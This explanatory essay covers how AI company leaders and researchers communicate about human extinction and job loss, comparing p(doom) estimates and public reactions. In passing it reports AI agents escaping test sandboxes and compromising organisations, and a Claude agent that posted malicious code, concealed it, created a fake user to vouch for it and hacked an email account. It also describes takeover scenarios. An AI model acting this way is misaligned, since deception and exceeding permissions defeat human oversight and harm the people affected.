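# How AI developers talk to the public about extinction and job loss, and why benefits and safeguards have been hard to explain

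## What developers say has gone wrong, and three explanations of it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Leaders and employees of these companies have warned for years that the technology could kill everyone and eliminate a large share of jobs, and the companies have kept building it. In August 2026, one of their chief executives said the industry had explained itself badly.

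Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast hosted by David Senra that AI builders had "not as a field done a very good job" of explaining the technology's upsides or how its downsides could be mitigated. The Free Press Journal reported the remark in *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). The episode came out on 23 August, amid what the Washington Examiner, in *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026), described as a rising backlash against the industry and the construction of data centres, the large computing sites that run AI.

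Altman also described what the public had been hearing, in remarks that Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reports at length. He said builders of AI had been talking of "a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world" and adding that they would race ahead anyway, because otherwise "those bad guys" would get there first. Or they had said that half of all jobs would go within a year and that they hoped everyone would be okay. This is a caricature. The closest real forecast to the jobs claim is probably that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, gives as the much narrower 50% of white-collar jobs. Many listeners took Altman to be criticizing Anthropic, but he said "we", and Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* collects his own remarks about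 the end of the world, going back to 2015.

His admission covers two failures that are easy to confuse. One concerns benefits, which he would rather present as "more power and personal freedom" for ordinary people. The other concerns mitigation, meaning anything that prevents or softens a harm, such as a technical safeguard, a law or income support. He credited the industry with offering two answers, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, in work or not) and a future in which work is optional. Both concern jobs, and he mentioned none about extinction.

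### Two dangers and their remedies

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans. Most warnings about it involve three ideas. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, and researchers call the effort to prevent it alignment. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off a system.

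A misaligned program that its operators can still shut down is a faulty product, but it need not be a catastrophe. The fear is of a misaligned system that nobody can control. Superintelligence matters because a system that out-thinks its overseers might foresee and defeat their attempts to stop it. Small versions of the problem have already occurred. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) mentions Anthropic models that broke out of their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test them, and compromised at least three organisations. It also mentions an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People disagree about how much we can infer about extinction from such incidents. The security experts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) thought the record justified tighter oversight but not panic.

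Job loss happens when AI works as its makers and buyers intend and costs less than a person. A perfectly aligned system might displace more workers than a flawed one, because employers could trust it with more work.

Extinction and job loss therefore call for different remedies. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so every remedy for it has to work beforehand: alignment research, testing before release, limits on building more powerful systems or, at the extreme, a ban. Governments can deal with lost jobs partly after the fact, through income support or retraining, and can adjust the help as they learn who needs it. A basic income would not change the risk of extinction. Slowing down is the one measure that might help with both. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei said in November 2026 that it may make sense to slow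 or stop some uses of AI, both to limit disruption to jobs and to limit AI's ability to develop stronger AI on its own.

In the Senra interview, which Huxiu translated into Chinese in *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), Altman named two main fears, loss of control and the concentration of power in a few hands in the name of preventing it. He therefore sees a badly chosen mitigation as a threat in itself, so even the people who are supposed to explain "how the downsides can be mitigated" disagree about it.

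### Who speaks and who listens

Chief executives have the largest audience. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speak through essays, interviews and legislative hearings. Altman also went on the comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025, where he agreed with almost every doubt Von raised about work and human purpose (Fortune, 2025). Policy chiefs and spokespeople state their company's position on particular laws. When Altman told Politico in October 2026 that some people would like a single lab to hold the technology and share out the gains, an Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company's proposed rules apply only to frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

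Researchers tend to be blunter when they post on their own account. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Newton, the post got 159 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. In a post that Zeteo reproduced in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon added that senior people "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible".

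The same statements reach audiences with quite different stakes. Workers hear a forecast about their livelihoods, while prospective recruits may hear a calling. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, writes that the company's sense of doom attracts talented people and gives them purpose more often than it drives people away.

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document that a company files in the United States before first selling shares to the public, and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The risk section ran to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). This length is poor evidence of alarm, since lawyers list risks partly to protect the company from later lawsuits. The newsletter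 writer Zvi Mowshowitz read the document closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot". Chakravorti, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), complained that the company had told investors a great deal about their own exposure but had told everyone else rather little.

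Lawmakers have drawn opposite lessons from developers' warnings. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei shortly before the share sale to object to an "alarmist approach", and called his comments "panic-inducing", as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. Senator Bernie Sanders cited developers' own admission that they do not fully understand the technology when he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

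The table below lists ten public statements in order. One is a post by Amodei from the week before Altman's interview. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied the post to his blog.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Sam Altman | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", with great companies in the meantime | Capital Brief |
| 2023 | Sam Altman | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" | Capital Brief |
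| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and hundreds of others | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Capital Brief |
| July 2025 | Sam Altman | Most fears about work and purpose are fair, but there is a hopeful path | Fortune |
| 15 August 2026 | Dario Amodei | The public's negative view of AI is "fundamentally a crisis of trust" | Willison |
| 23 August 2026 | Sam Altman | The field has explained neither the benefits nor the mitigations well | Windows Central |
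| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | The chance that AI kills all humans is ">10% within the next decade" | Newton |
| October 2026 | Sam Altman | The world should accept "some bad things" for AI's benefits, but not a serious loss of control | Stanciuc |
| October 2026 | Anthropic, to investors | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Nolan |
| 25 November 2026 | Dario Amodei | Rival executives "repeat slogans" about human control and change nothing in their products | Mills |

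### Wording, trust or substance

Altman and Amodei agree that the public has turned against AI. They disagree about why, and so do the people who commented on them.

Altman put much of the blame on wording, saying that the industry made AI sound terrifying and left out the rest. The investor Gavin Baker had already argued that Amodei's warnings helped to drive the backlash, according to PYMNTS in *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, also criticized Amodei's constant talk of a safety problem. If they are right, hostility should fall when the same speaker presents the same facts but stresses different aspects of them, a change that researchers call framing.

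There has already been a rough test of this. Ma reports that by August 2026 Amodei had toned down his jobs warning and was calling AI a multiplier of output, and that Altman had made a similar change, as both companies moved toward going public. The backlash was still growing that month. This is only weak evidence against the wording explanation, because old clips keep circulating and the attack on Hugging Face was still recent news.

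Amodei's phrase "crisis of trust" suggests instead that the problem lies with the speakers. Newton lists reasons to think AI companies are "flawed messengers". Listeners can suspect them of marketing, of shifting blame, or of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Someone with these suspicions will discount a warning as hype and a reassurance as salesmanship. If this explanation is right, a better script from the same executive won't help, but the same words should work when they come from a speaker with no stake in the outcome.

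Coxon's resignation looks like an example of this. He said roughly what others in the industry had said for years, but he had just given up his job, and his warning drew attention at once. Resigning is a costly signal, meaning one that an insincere speaker would be unwilling to send. Hubinger's case complicates this reading. He had issued similar warnings since at least 2022, when he guessed in a talk that a model which thought it could kill us would do so, and in 2026 he was still paid by an AI company. His post nevertheless got 41 million views. Coxon's thread no doubt helped it spread, but much else had changed since 2022, including that models had carried out real break-ins. The view count also measures only attention, so it doesn't show that anyone came to believe him.

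The remaining possibility is that developers have little to explain, because the benefits or the remedies do not yet exist. Amodei conceded part of this when he wrote that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises", a line that Semafor also highlighted in *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). The Windows Central article goes further and argues that most people do not find AI very useful. That is hard to reconcile with the billion ChatGPT users in Huxiu's summary of the Senra interview, though a person can use a chatbot every day and still see no benefit to society that would justify the risks. The lack of remedies is clearer. Altman wants the industry to explain a complete safeguard, but Hubinger says there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so no such safeguard exists for the gravest danger.

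If the problem is substance, delivering benefits and safeguards should improve opinion, while new wording or new speakers should barely change it. What is delivered would also have to address the specific complaint. A cure for a cancer might persuade people that the benefits are real without making them less afraid of losing control, and a generous income scheme might calm workers without reassuring anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate.

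The three causes can operate together and may reinforce one another, because broken promises breed distrust and a warning is more frightening when no remedy comes with it. It is also unclear what counts as "help". Altman treats a frightened public as a sign of failure, but if Hubinger's estimate is close to right, a frightened reader has understood him correctly. Some of the explanations are easier to test than others. Experimenters can soften a text or put a different name on it and compare readers' answers. They cannot give a cancer cure or a working safeguard to half the respondents in a survey, so the evidence on substance has to come from slower, less controlled comparisons. Even if new wording and new speakers failed, that would not by itself prove that delivering benefits and safeguards would succeed.

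## What developers say about human extinction

The "25% chance we're going to destroy the world" in Altman's caricature probably began as a remark by Amodei. In 2025 Amodei said he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", as Axios recalled in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Altman kept the number but changed the outcome. Things could go really badly without the world being destroyed, for instance if a dictator used AI to stay in power permanently. People in the field call such a number a p(doom), a speaker's personal probability of an AI catastrophe. Speakers often give one without saying which catastrophe they mean, by when, or on what assumptions, so it helps to check what each of them claimed.

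### From a blog post to a joint statement

In a two-part blog post, *Machine intelligence* (2015), published before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was a more certain danger but unlikely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine could wipe people out without malice, much as we wash bacteria off our hands, because most goals can make use of resources that people are using. He added that survival would be a useful subgoal for programs with many different goals, so a drive to survive could appear even if nobody had asked for one. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, and arguments about extinction still rely on it heavily.

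Altman did not think a good outcome would happen by default. He wanted governments to watch the leading projects and impose safeguards, though he doubted that these would stop anything except accidents. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" Amodei, so the heads of the two rival companies have both known this argument for more than a decade.

The post, in which Sam Altman discussed the risk seriously in 2015, is a better guide to his views than his more famous line from that year about the end of the world and the great companies that would come first. He delivered the line in June, on stage at an Airbnb conference, when he was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. Business Insider, in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, included it in a list of highlights from the interview, which also covered coal plants. Galef (2015), in *Sam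 Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, reported that he also said in the interview that as president he would commit perhaps $100 billion to research on AI safety. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, judged the famous line at least partly a joke.

On 30 May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The list of signatories also includes the heads of two smaller developers, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, as well as two co-founders of Elon Musk's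 company xAI and several professors at Chinese institutions.

The organisers noted in their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed the statement but none from Meta had. IT Brew reported in *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) that Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign, although Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, did.

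The sentence contains no probability, date or proposal, and signing it did not commit anyone to act. The centre explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted them to know how many others shared that concern. Keeping the statement short helped with this, but it also let people sign who agreed on very little else. People who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in two could both honestly sign.

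### Amodei's long warning

Amodei (2026) was much more specific in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, which sorts the dangers of what he calls "powerful AI" into five groups. One is "autonomy risks", in which systems turn out unpredictable or misaligned. Others cover individuals or small groups using AI to make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, and a state using it to impose totalitarian rule.

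Axios saw Amodei's 38-page text in advance and quoted long passages in its *Behind the Curtain* column. Amodei asks the reader to imagine that a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in about 2027, with perhaps 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate. He thinks a competent security official would tell the head of state that this was the gravest threat to national security in a century or more. He does not treat the date as settled. He writes that AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if progress continues at its exponential pace, which he calls "not certain".

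Of the ways people might misuse AI, he worried most about biological attacks. He thought a large one was a real possibility and might cause millions of casualties, though he would bet against such attacks happening as soon as they became possible. He also considered AI companies a danger because they could use their products to brainwash their customers. Most of these disasters would leave most people alive, but any of them would count as things going really, really badly, so the 25% figure alone doesn't show how likely he thought extinction was.

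Amodei said he wanted to "jolt people awake", but he used a mild term, "autonomy risks", for the possibility that AI takes control and kills people. An employee's resignation in September, rather than his warning, brought that possibility to the wider public.

### The week of 8 September 2026

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a large body of text. About four months of that were at Anthropic, and he left two months before his shares would have vested, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

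*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. In his thread, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Zeteo, he told CNN the next day that he was less afraid of what present models can do than of AI "making itself more intelligent".

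The Associated Press, in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), put the audience at more than 100 million overnight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) column of 10 September reported 142 million views, and the count eventually reached 159 million. A view on X means only that a post appeared on a screen. The end-of-the-decade claim came further down the thread, and the post containing it had 24 million views when Zeteo copied it. Many people may therefore have seen the resignation and the charge of gambling without the claim that explained them.

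Evan Hubinger replied less than an hour and a half after that post, according to the time stamps in Zeteo's copies. He put the chance that all humans will die within ten years at more than 10%, which is more exact than most estimates because it specifies both an outcome and a time limit. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that it had no plan and was "not clearly on track" to have one. An outsider could dismiss Coxon as a junior researcher who had only just arrived, but Hubinger was harder to dismiss because he leads Anthropic's research on the problem.

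Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable models, also wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come within a few years and that senior staff tended to be more worried than junior ones, as The Nightly reported in *Anthropic researchers warn AI could ‘kill all humans’ within a decade*. Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, wrote that nobody had a viable scientific plan for the risks of AI that repeatedly improves itself. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but found the pace "frankly terrifying". These people chose to reply, so they are a poor sample of the workforce. But about 1,400 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter in July asking the US government to develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

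Paul Christiano's comment carried weight because he had led alignment research at OpenAI and later safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That Wednesday he also joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. He wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". Hubinger gave a single overall probability, whereas Christiano was nearly certain that people would lose control in that case but did not say how likely that case was.

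### How Washington took it

Many lawmakers treated the posts as an admission. Senator Bernie Sanders said "the very people building this technology" had conceded that it could threaten humanity's future, and he arranged a briefing for senators. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the 2023 statement, renewed his push for a bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems so that a person could always turn them off.

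Surprisingly, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had been among the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, now called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Rozen reported for Reuters that Cruz also told viewers of the talk show *The View* about legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", and said he was working on a bill with John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had been working on the bill since before the posts, so Coxon didn't prompt it.

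The proposals also assume different dangers. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, which makes sense if nobody could control it. A kill switch helps only if the system lets people use it or is too weak to stop them, and Hubinger and Christiano doubt that either would be true of a superintelligence. A kill switch would be more useful against the sort of agent that had broken out of test environments that summer.

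Many people in power were unmoved. A senior Democrat on a House committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent. President Trump said he was worried about losing the AI race, not about AI causing extinction, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the warnings a "doom loop" while his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models.

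### Toronto, two months later

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in November, on the evenings of the 9th to the 11th according to the AI Safety Foundation's page *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers, hosted them.

Christiano began by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called his most important sentence. Wells (2026) recorded his definition in *Driverless*. In a takeover, AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and a person could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if humans could no longer keep the environment habitable. He considered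 a takeover terrible even if everybody lived, because people would no longer govern themselves. If development continued as fast as possible, he put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip".

He offered a recent case as a small version of the problem. Earlier in 2026, during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When human maintainers got in its way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent to pose as a user and vouch for the code. It also hacked a maintainer's email. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026) describes both the case and Hinton's part of the programme in *'Sock puppets'*. Hinton said that for most of his career he and his colleagues had assumed that machines more intelligent than people would be a good thing. He compared supervising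 such a machine to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and thought the real gap could be much larger.

In a podcast released on 16 November, a few days after the lectures, Christiano said that the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano stressed he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

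### Why nobody can average these figures

The table lists the estimates side by side, as newspapers tend to, but adds what each speaker meant, as far as he explained it. The figures for LeCun and for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, come from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025).

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Time limit | Condition | Source |
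|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | None given | None given | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe, not further defined | None given | None given | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None given | Stanciuc |
| Paul Christiano, lecture | About 50% | AI takeover | 3 years | Development as fast as possible | Wells |
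| Paul Christiano, podcast | About 10% | AI takeover | 1 year | Higher if developers race without precautions | Constantin |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe | None given | None given | Field |
| Yann LeCun | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe | None given | None given | Field |

Amodei's 25% doesn't necessarily mean he is more worried than Hubinger, who gave 10%. Amodei's estimate covers a wider range of outcomes and has no deadline, and either difference makes a probability higher. "Existential catastrophe" is also broader than extinction, because philosophers use the term for anything that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The AI takeover Christiano describes could happen without killing anyone.

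Christiano's two figures are compatible because they rest on different conditions. At a constant yearly rate, an even chance over three years is about 21% a year, twice the 10% he gave on the podcast. But the even chance assumes the industry proceeds at full speed, and he told the Toronto audience that much of the risk lay beyond the first year. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. If all the takeover risk came through superintelligence, a 10% risk of takeover and a one-third chance of superintelligence would imply a risk of roughly 30% once superintelligence exists. He could defend 10%, 30% or 50% as his p(doom), depending on the question.

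The assumed chance that safety research succeeds matters at least as much, and hardly anyone states it. Suppose a researcher thinks alignment work has an 80% chance of succeeding, and that if it fails there is a 50% chance that everyone dies. Her overall estimate of extinction risk is 10%, but if asked for the risk should the work fail, she would say 50%. Both answers are honest, and headline writers will prefer the second. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan makes this ambiguity worse, because a listener may take 10% as the risk without a plan, when it may already include the hope that somebody finds one.

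Even careful speakers cannot control how others retell what they say. Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That could be true even if the probability were well under 50%, because every other single cause could be less likely. Wells's subtitle, "AI will probably kill most of us", is a stronger claim.

### What one in ten sounds like

Hubinger's estimate is easier to judge as a yearly rate. If the danger is the same every year, a 90% chance of surviving ten years means a 98.95% chance of surviving each year (the tenth root of 0.9), or a yearly risk of about 1.05%. Assuming a constant rate is probably a poor simplification, because most people who worry about extinction expect the danger to rise steeply as AI begins to improve itself.

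Engineers would consider a risk of 1.05% a year extraordinarily high. Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance for large aircraft, a failure that would destroy the plane should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Spread over the hours of a year, Hubinger's figure comes to about 1.2 in a million per hour, some 1,200 times as high. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 a year, about a hundredth of Hubinger's yearly rate.

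The reactor benchmark applies to a single reactor, and the world has more than 400. If all of them were exactly at the limit, a core would suffer serious damage somewhere about every 25 years, a worldwide rate of about 4% a year, which is higher than Hubinger's figure. People tolerate this because a damaged core is a local disaster and may not kill anyone if the containment holds. Extinction would leave no survivors and no chance to try again, so the tolerable limit for it ought to be far lower than for either machine.

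Researchers nevertheless discuss such numbers over lunch, which is less callous than it sounds. The aviation figure is based on component tests and decades of flight records, but there are no records of superintelligence, so a p(doom) is a degree of belief. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for what Axios called "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". A researcher may settle on 10% because she finds the argument for disaster plausible, sees several places where it could fail, and can't justify either 1% or 50%. She expects to revise the number as evidence comes in.

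Outsiders hear the same number as a safety report. Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and that the company didn't yet know how to make it safe. Telling the passengers that the estimate was very uncertain would not reassure them. In aviation, uncertainty counts against the manufacturer, which has to show that a design is safe before anyone may fly in it.

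I would not call the public's alarm a simple misunderstanding, because a 10% risk is as good a reason for precaution when the estimate reflects ignorance as when it is based on records.

More research might lower a risk estimate that reflects ignorance, or show that the risk was larger than anyone thought, but a risk built into a system's design stays the same until somebody changes the design. Researchers who say 10% because they are uncertain are often also asking for time to learn more, though listeners can't tell that from the number alone.

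### Tool or agent

Experts disagree about more than their numerical estimates. Severin Field tried to find out why in the survey that the figures for Yampolskiy and LeCun come from. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated how much they agreed with nine statements and how familiar they were with various technical ideas.

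The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Respondents in the second saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The professions differed sharply on whether we can always turn AI off. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29.

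Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. He concludes that explaining the basic concepts more clearly would help. It might, but the survey cannot show that, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, about ten people, and most of them came through a single fellowship on AI safety. The result that generalizes best is that 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. Some respondents must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible.

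LeCun's near-zero estimate fits the tool view, at least in its conclusion. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, told Business Insider in September that he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else, helped by a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines, and that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best where it leads.

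Ball has a point that skill at training a language model does not make anyone good at forecasting the end of civilisation, and interviewers seldom asked Coxon or Hubinger how they had reached their views. His account of the story's origins is less convincing, because he himself mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Altman recommended in his blog post before he had an AI company to promote. Even if the industry had invented the argument, it could still be correct.

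Marcus's challenge is harder to meet. Those who fear extinction can answer that a novice playing a chess champion can predict who will win without being able to predict the winning move. They can also point to behavior that once appeared only in thought experiments, such as the Claude agent that invented a supporter to get its code accepted. Both replies are incomplete. The chess comparison applies only if AI will have goals of its own, and the two clusters in Field's survey disagree about whether it will. The Claude agent deceived people to finish a task that people had set, and nothing in the episode suggests a wish to be rid of them.

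Altman's 2015 argument was meant to fill that gap. He argued that a system pursuing an ordinary task could cause human extinction if it had enough power and no regard for people. The incidents of 2026 make the lack of regard easier to believe. They don't show that a system could acquire that much power, or that it would use it to kill everyone, which would be far harder than taking control. Marcus's objection is therefore stronger against Hubinger's claim than against Christiano's, because a takeover requires only that nobody can stop the machines.

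## What developers say about job loss

Forecasts about jobs are easier to check than forecasts about extinction. Governments count the unemployed every month, whereas no one would be left after an extinction to check the forecasts. Some of the best-known job forecasts also have deadlines. Still, much of the argument about them is over what the speakers claimed, because people who repeat a forecast tend to drop its qualifiers.

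### From "destroy jobs" to half of entry-level work

Altman has talked for more than a decade about AI eliminating jobs. *AI's big messaging pivot*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, reports that in 2014 he warned of "a new idle class" and considered a basic income as a remedy. In 2015, according to Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*, he told people "My job is to help people destroy jobs". He did not say in either remark when jobs would disappear or how many.

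In 2023 Altman sounded hopeful at some times and alarming at others. In February, *ChatGPT creator* (Hetzner, 2023) reported that he expected AI to be a "force for economic empowerment". Later that year, when a journalist asked him whether very capable AI systems would assist office workers or replace them, he replied, "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop" (Andersen, 2023, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*). People who quote this line usually leave out that he also imagined far better jobs taking their place, though he didn't know what they would be. He suggested that we would still want human teachers, which Andersen found hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for AI tutors.

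Amodei was the first of the two to give numbers. In an interview published by Axios on 28 May 2025, he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That warning is paraphrased, but Amodei described in his own words a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

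Later accounts broadened the forecast. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, and Ma both report Amodei as claiming that AI could eliminate 50% of white-collar jobs. That would include senior accountants and law firm partners as well as their trainees. In August, Altman caricatured the forecast as half of all jobs disappearing within a year.

Amodei's two figures, the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment of 10% to 20%, are also hard to reconcile. Unemployment in the United States was about 4% when he spoke, so another 6% of the labour force would have to be out of work for it to reach 10%. If the entry-level losses were the only cause, and nobody who lost a job found another, entry-level white-collar jobs would have to make up about 12% of the total. For unemployment to reach 20%, they would have to make up about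 32%, which is far too many. Reaching 20% would therefore require experienced or manual workers to lose their jobs as well, but most retellings mention only beginners.

He might expect this because, as he wrote in a January 2026 essay, he sees AI as a "general labor substitute for humans" that would move from less skilled work to more skilled work. If he is right, retraining people for better jobs won't help for long, because AI will soon do those jobs too.

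In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who had by then left Inflection to run Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". He gave lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people as examples, and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Fortune's headline changed this to "all white-collar work", although the article, Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, kept the word "tasks". Gizmodo also left out a qualification when it quoted him as saying in 2024 that AI models "are fundamentally labor-replacing tools". Fortune (2024) has the whole sentence, which was about the long term and what would happen if society left the tools "completely to the market".

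### The softer tone of 2026

In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, complained to the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Angelo (2026) connects his remarks with two attacks. In San Francisco, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. In Indiana, someone fired 13 bullets into the house of a city councilman who supported a data centre, and left a sign saying "no data centers".

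Four months before Altman said much the same, Lehane said the industry had to do "a much better job" of explaining why AI would be good for people and their families. He mocked both the "doomers" and the optimists who promise everybody a beach house. The violence was a good reason to worry about the public mood, but it had little to do with job forecasts. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had written a manifesto about human extinction, and the sign in Indiana was about a building. A year earlier, Lehane had thought it important to "really be straight up" about which groups of workers AI might displace.

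Altman changed his message on 26 May, on stage in Sydney with the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. He said he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026), he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong about this". Instead of citing employment figures, he described letting an AI answer his messages and then going back to answering some himself, because people care about dealing with a person.

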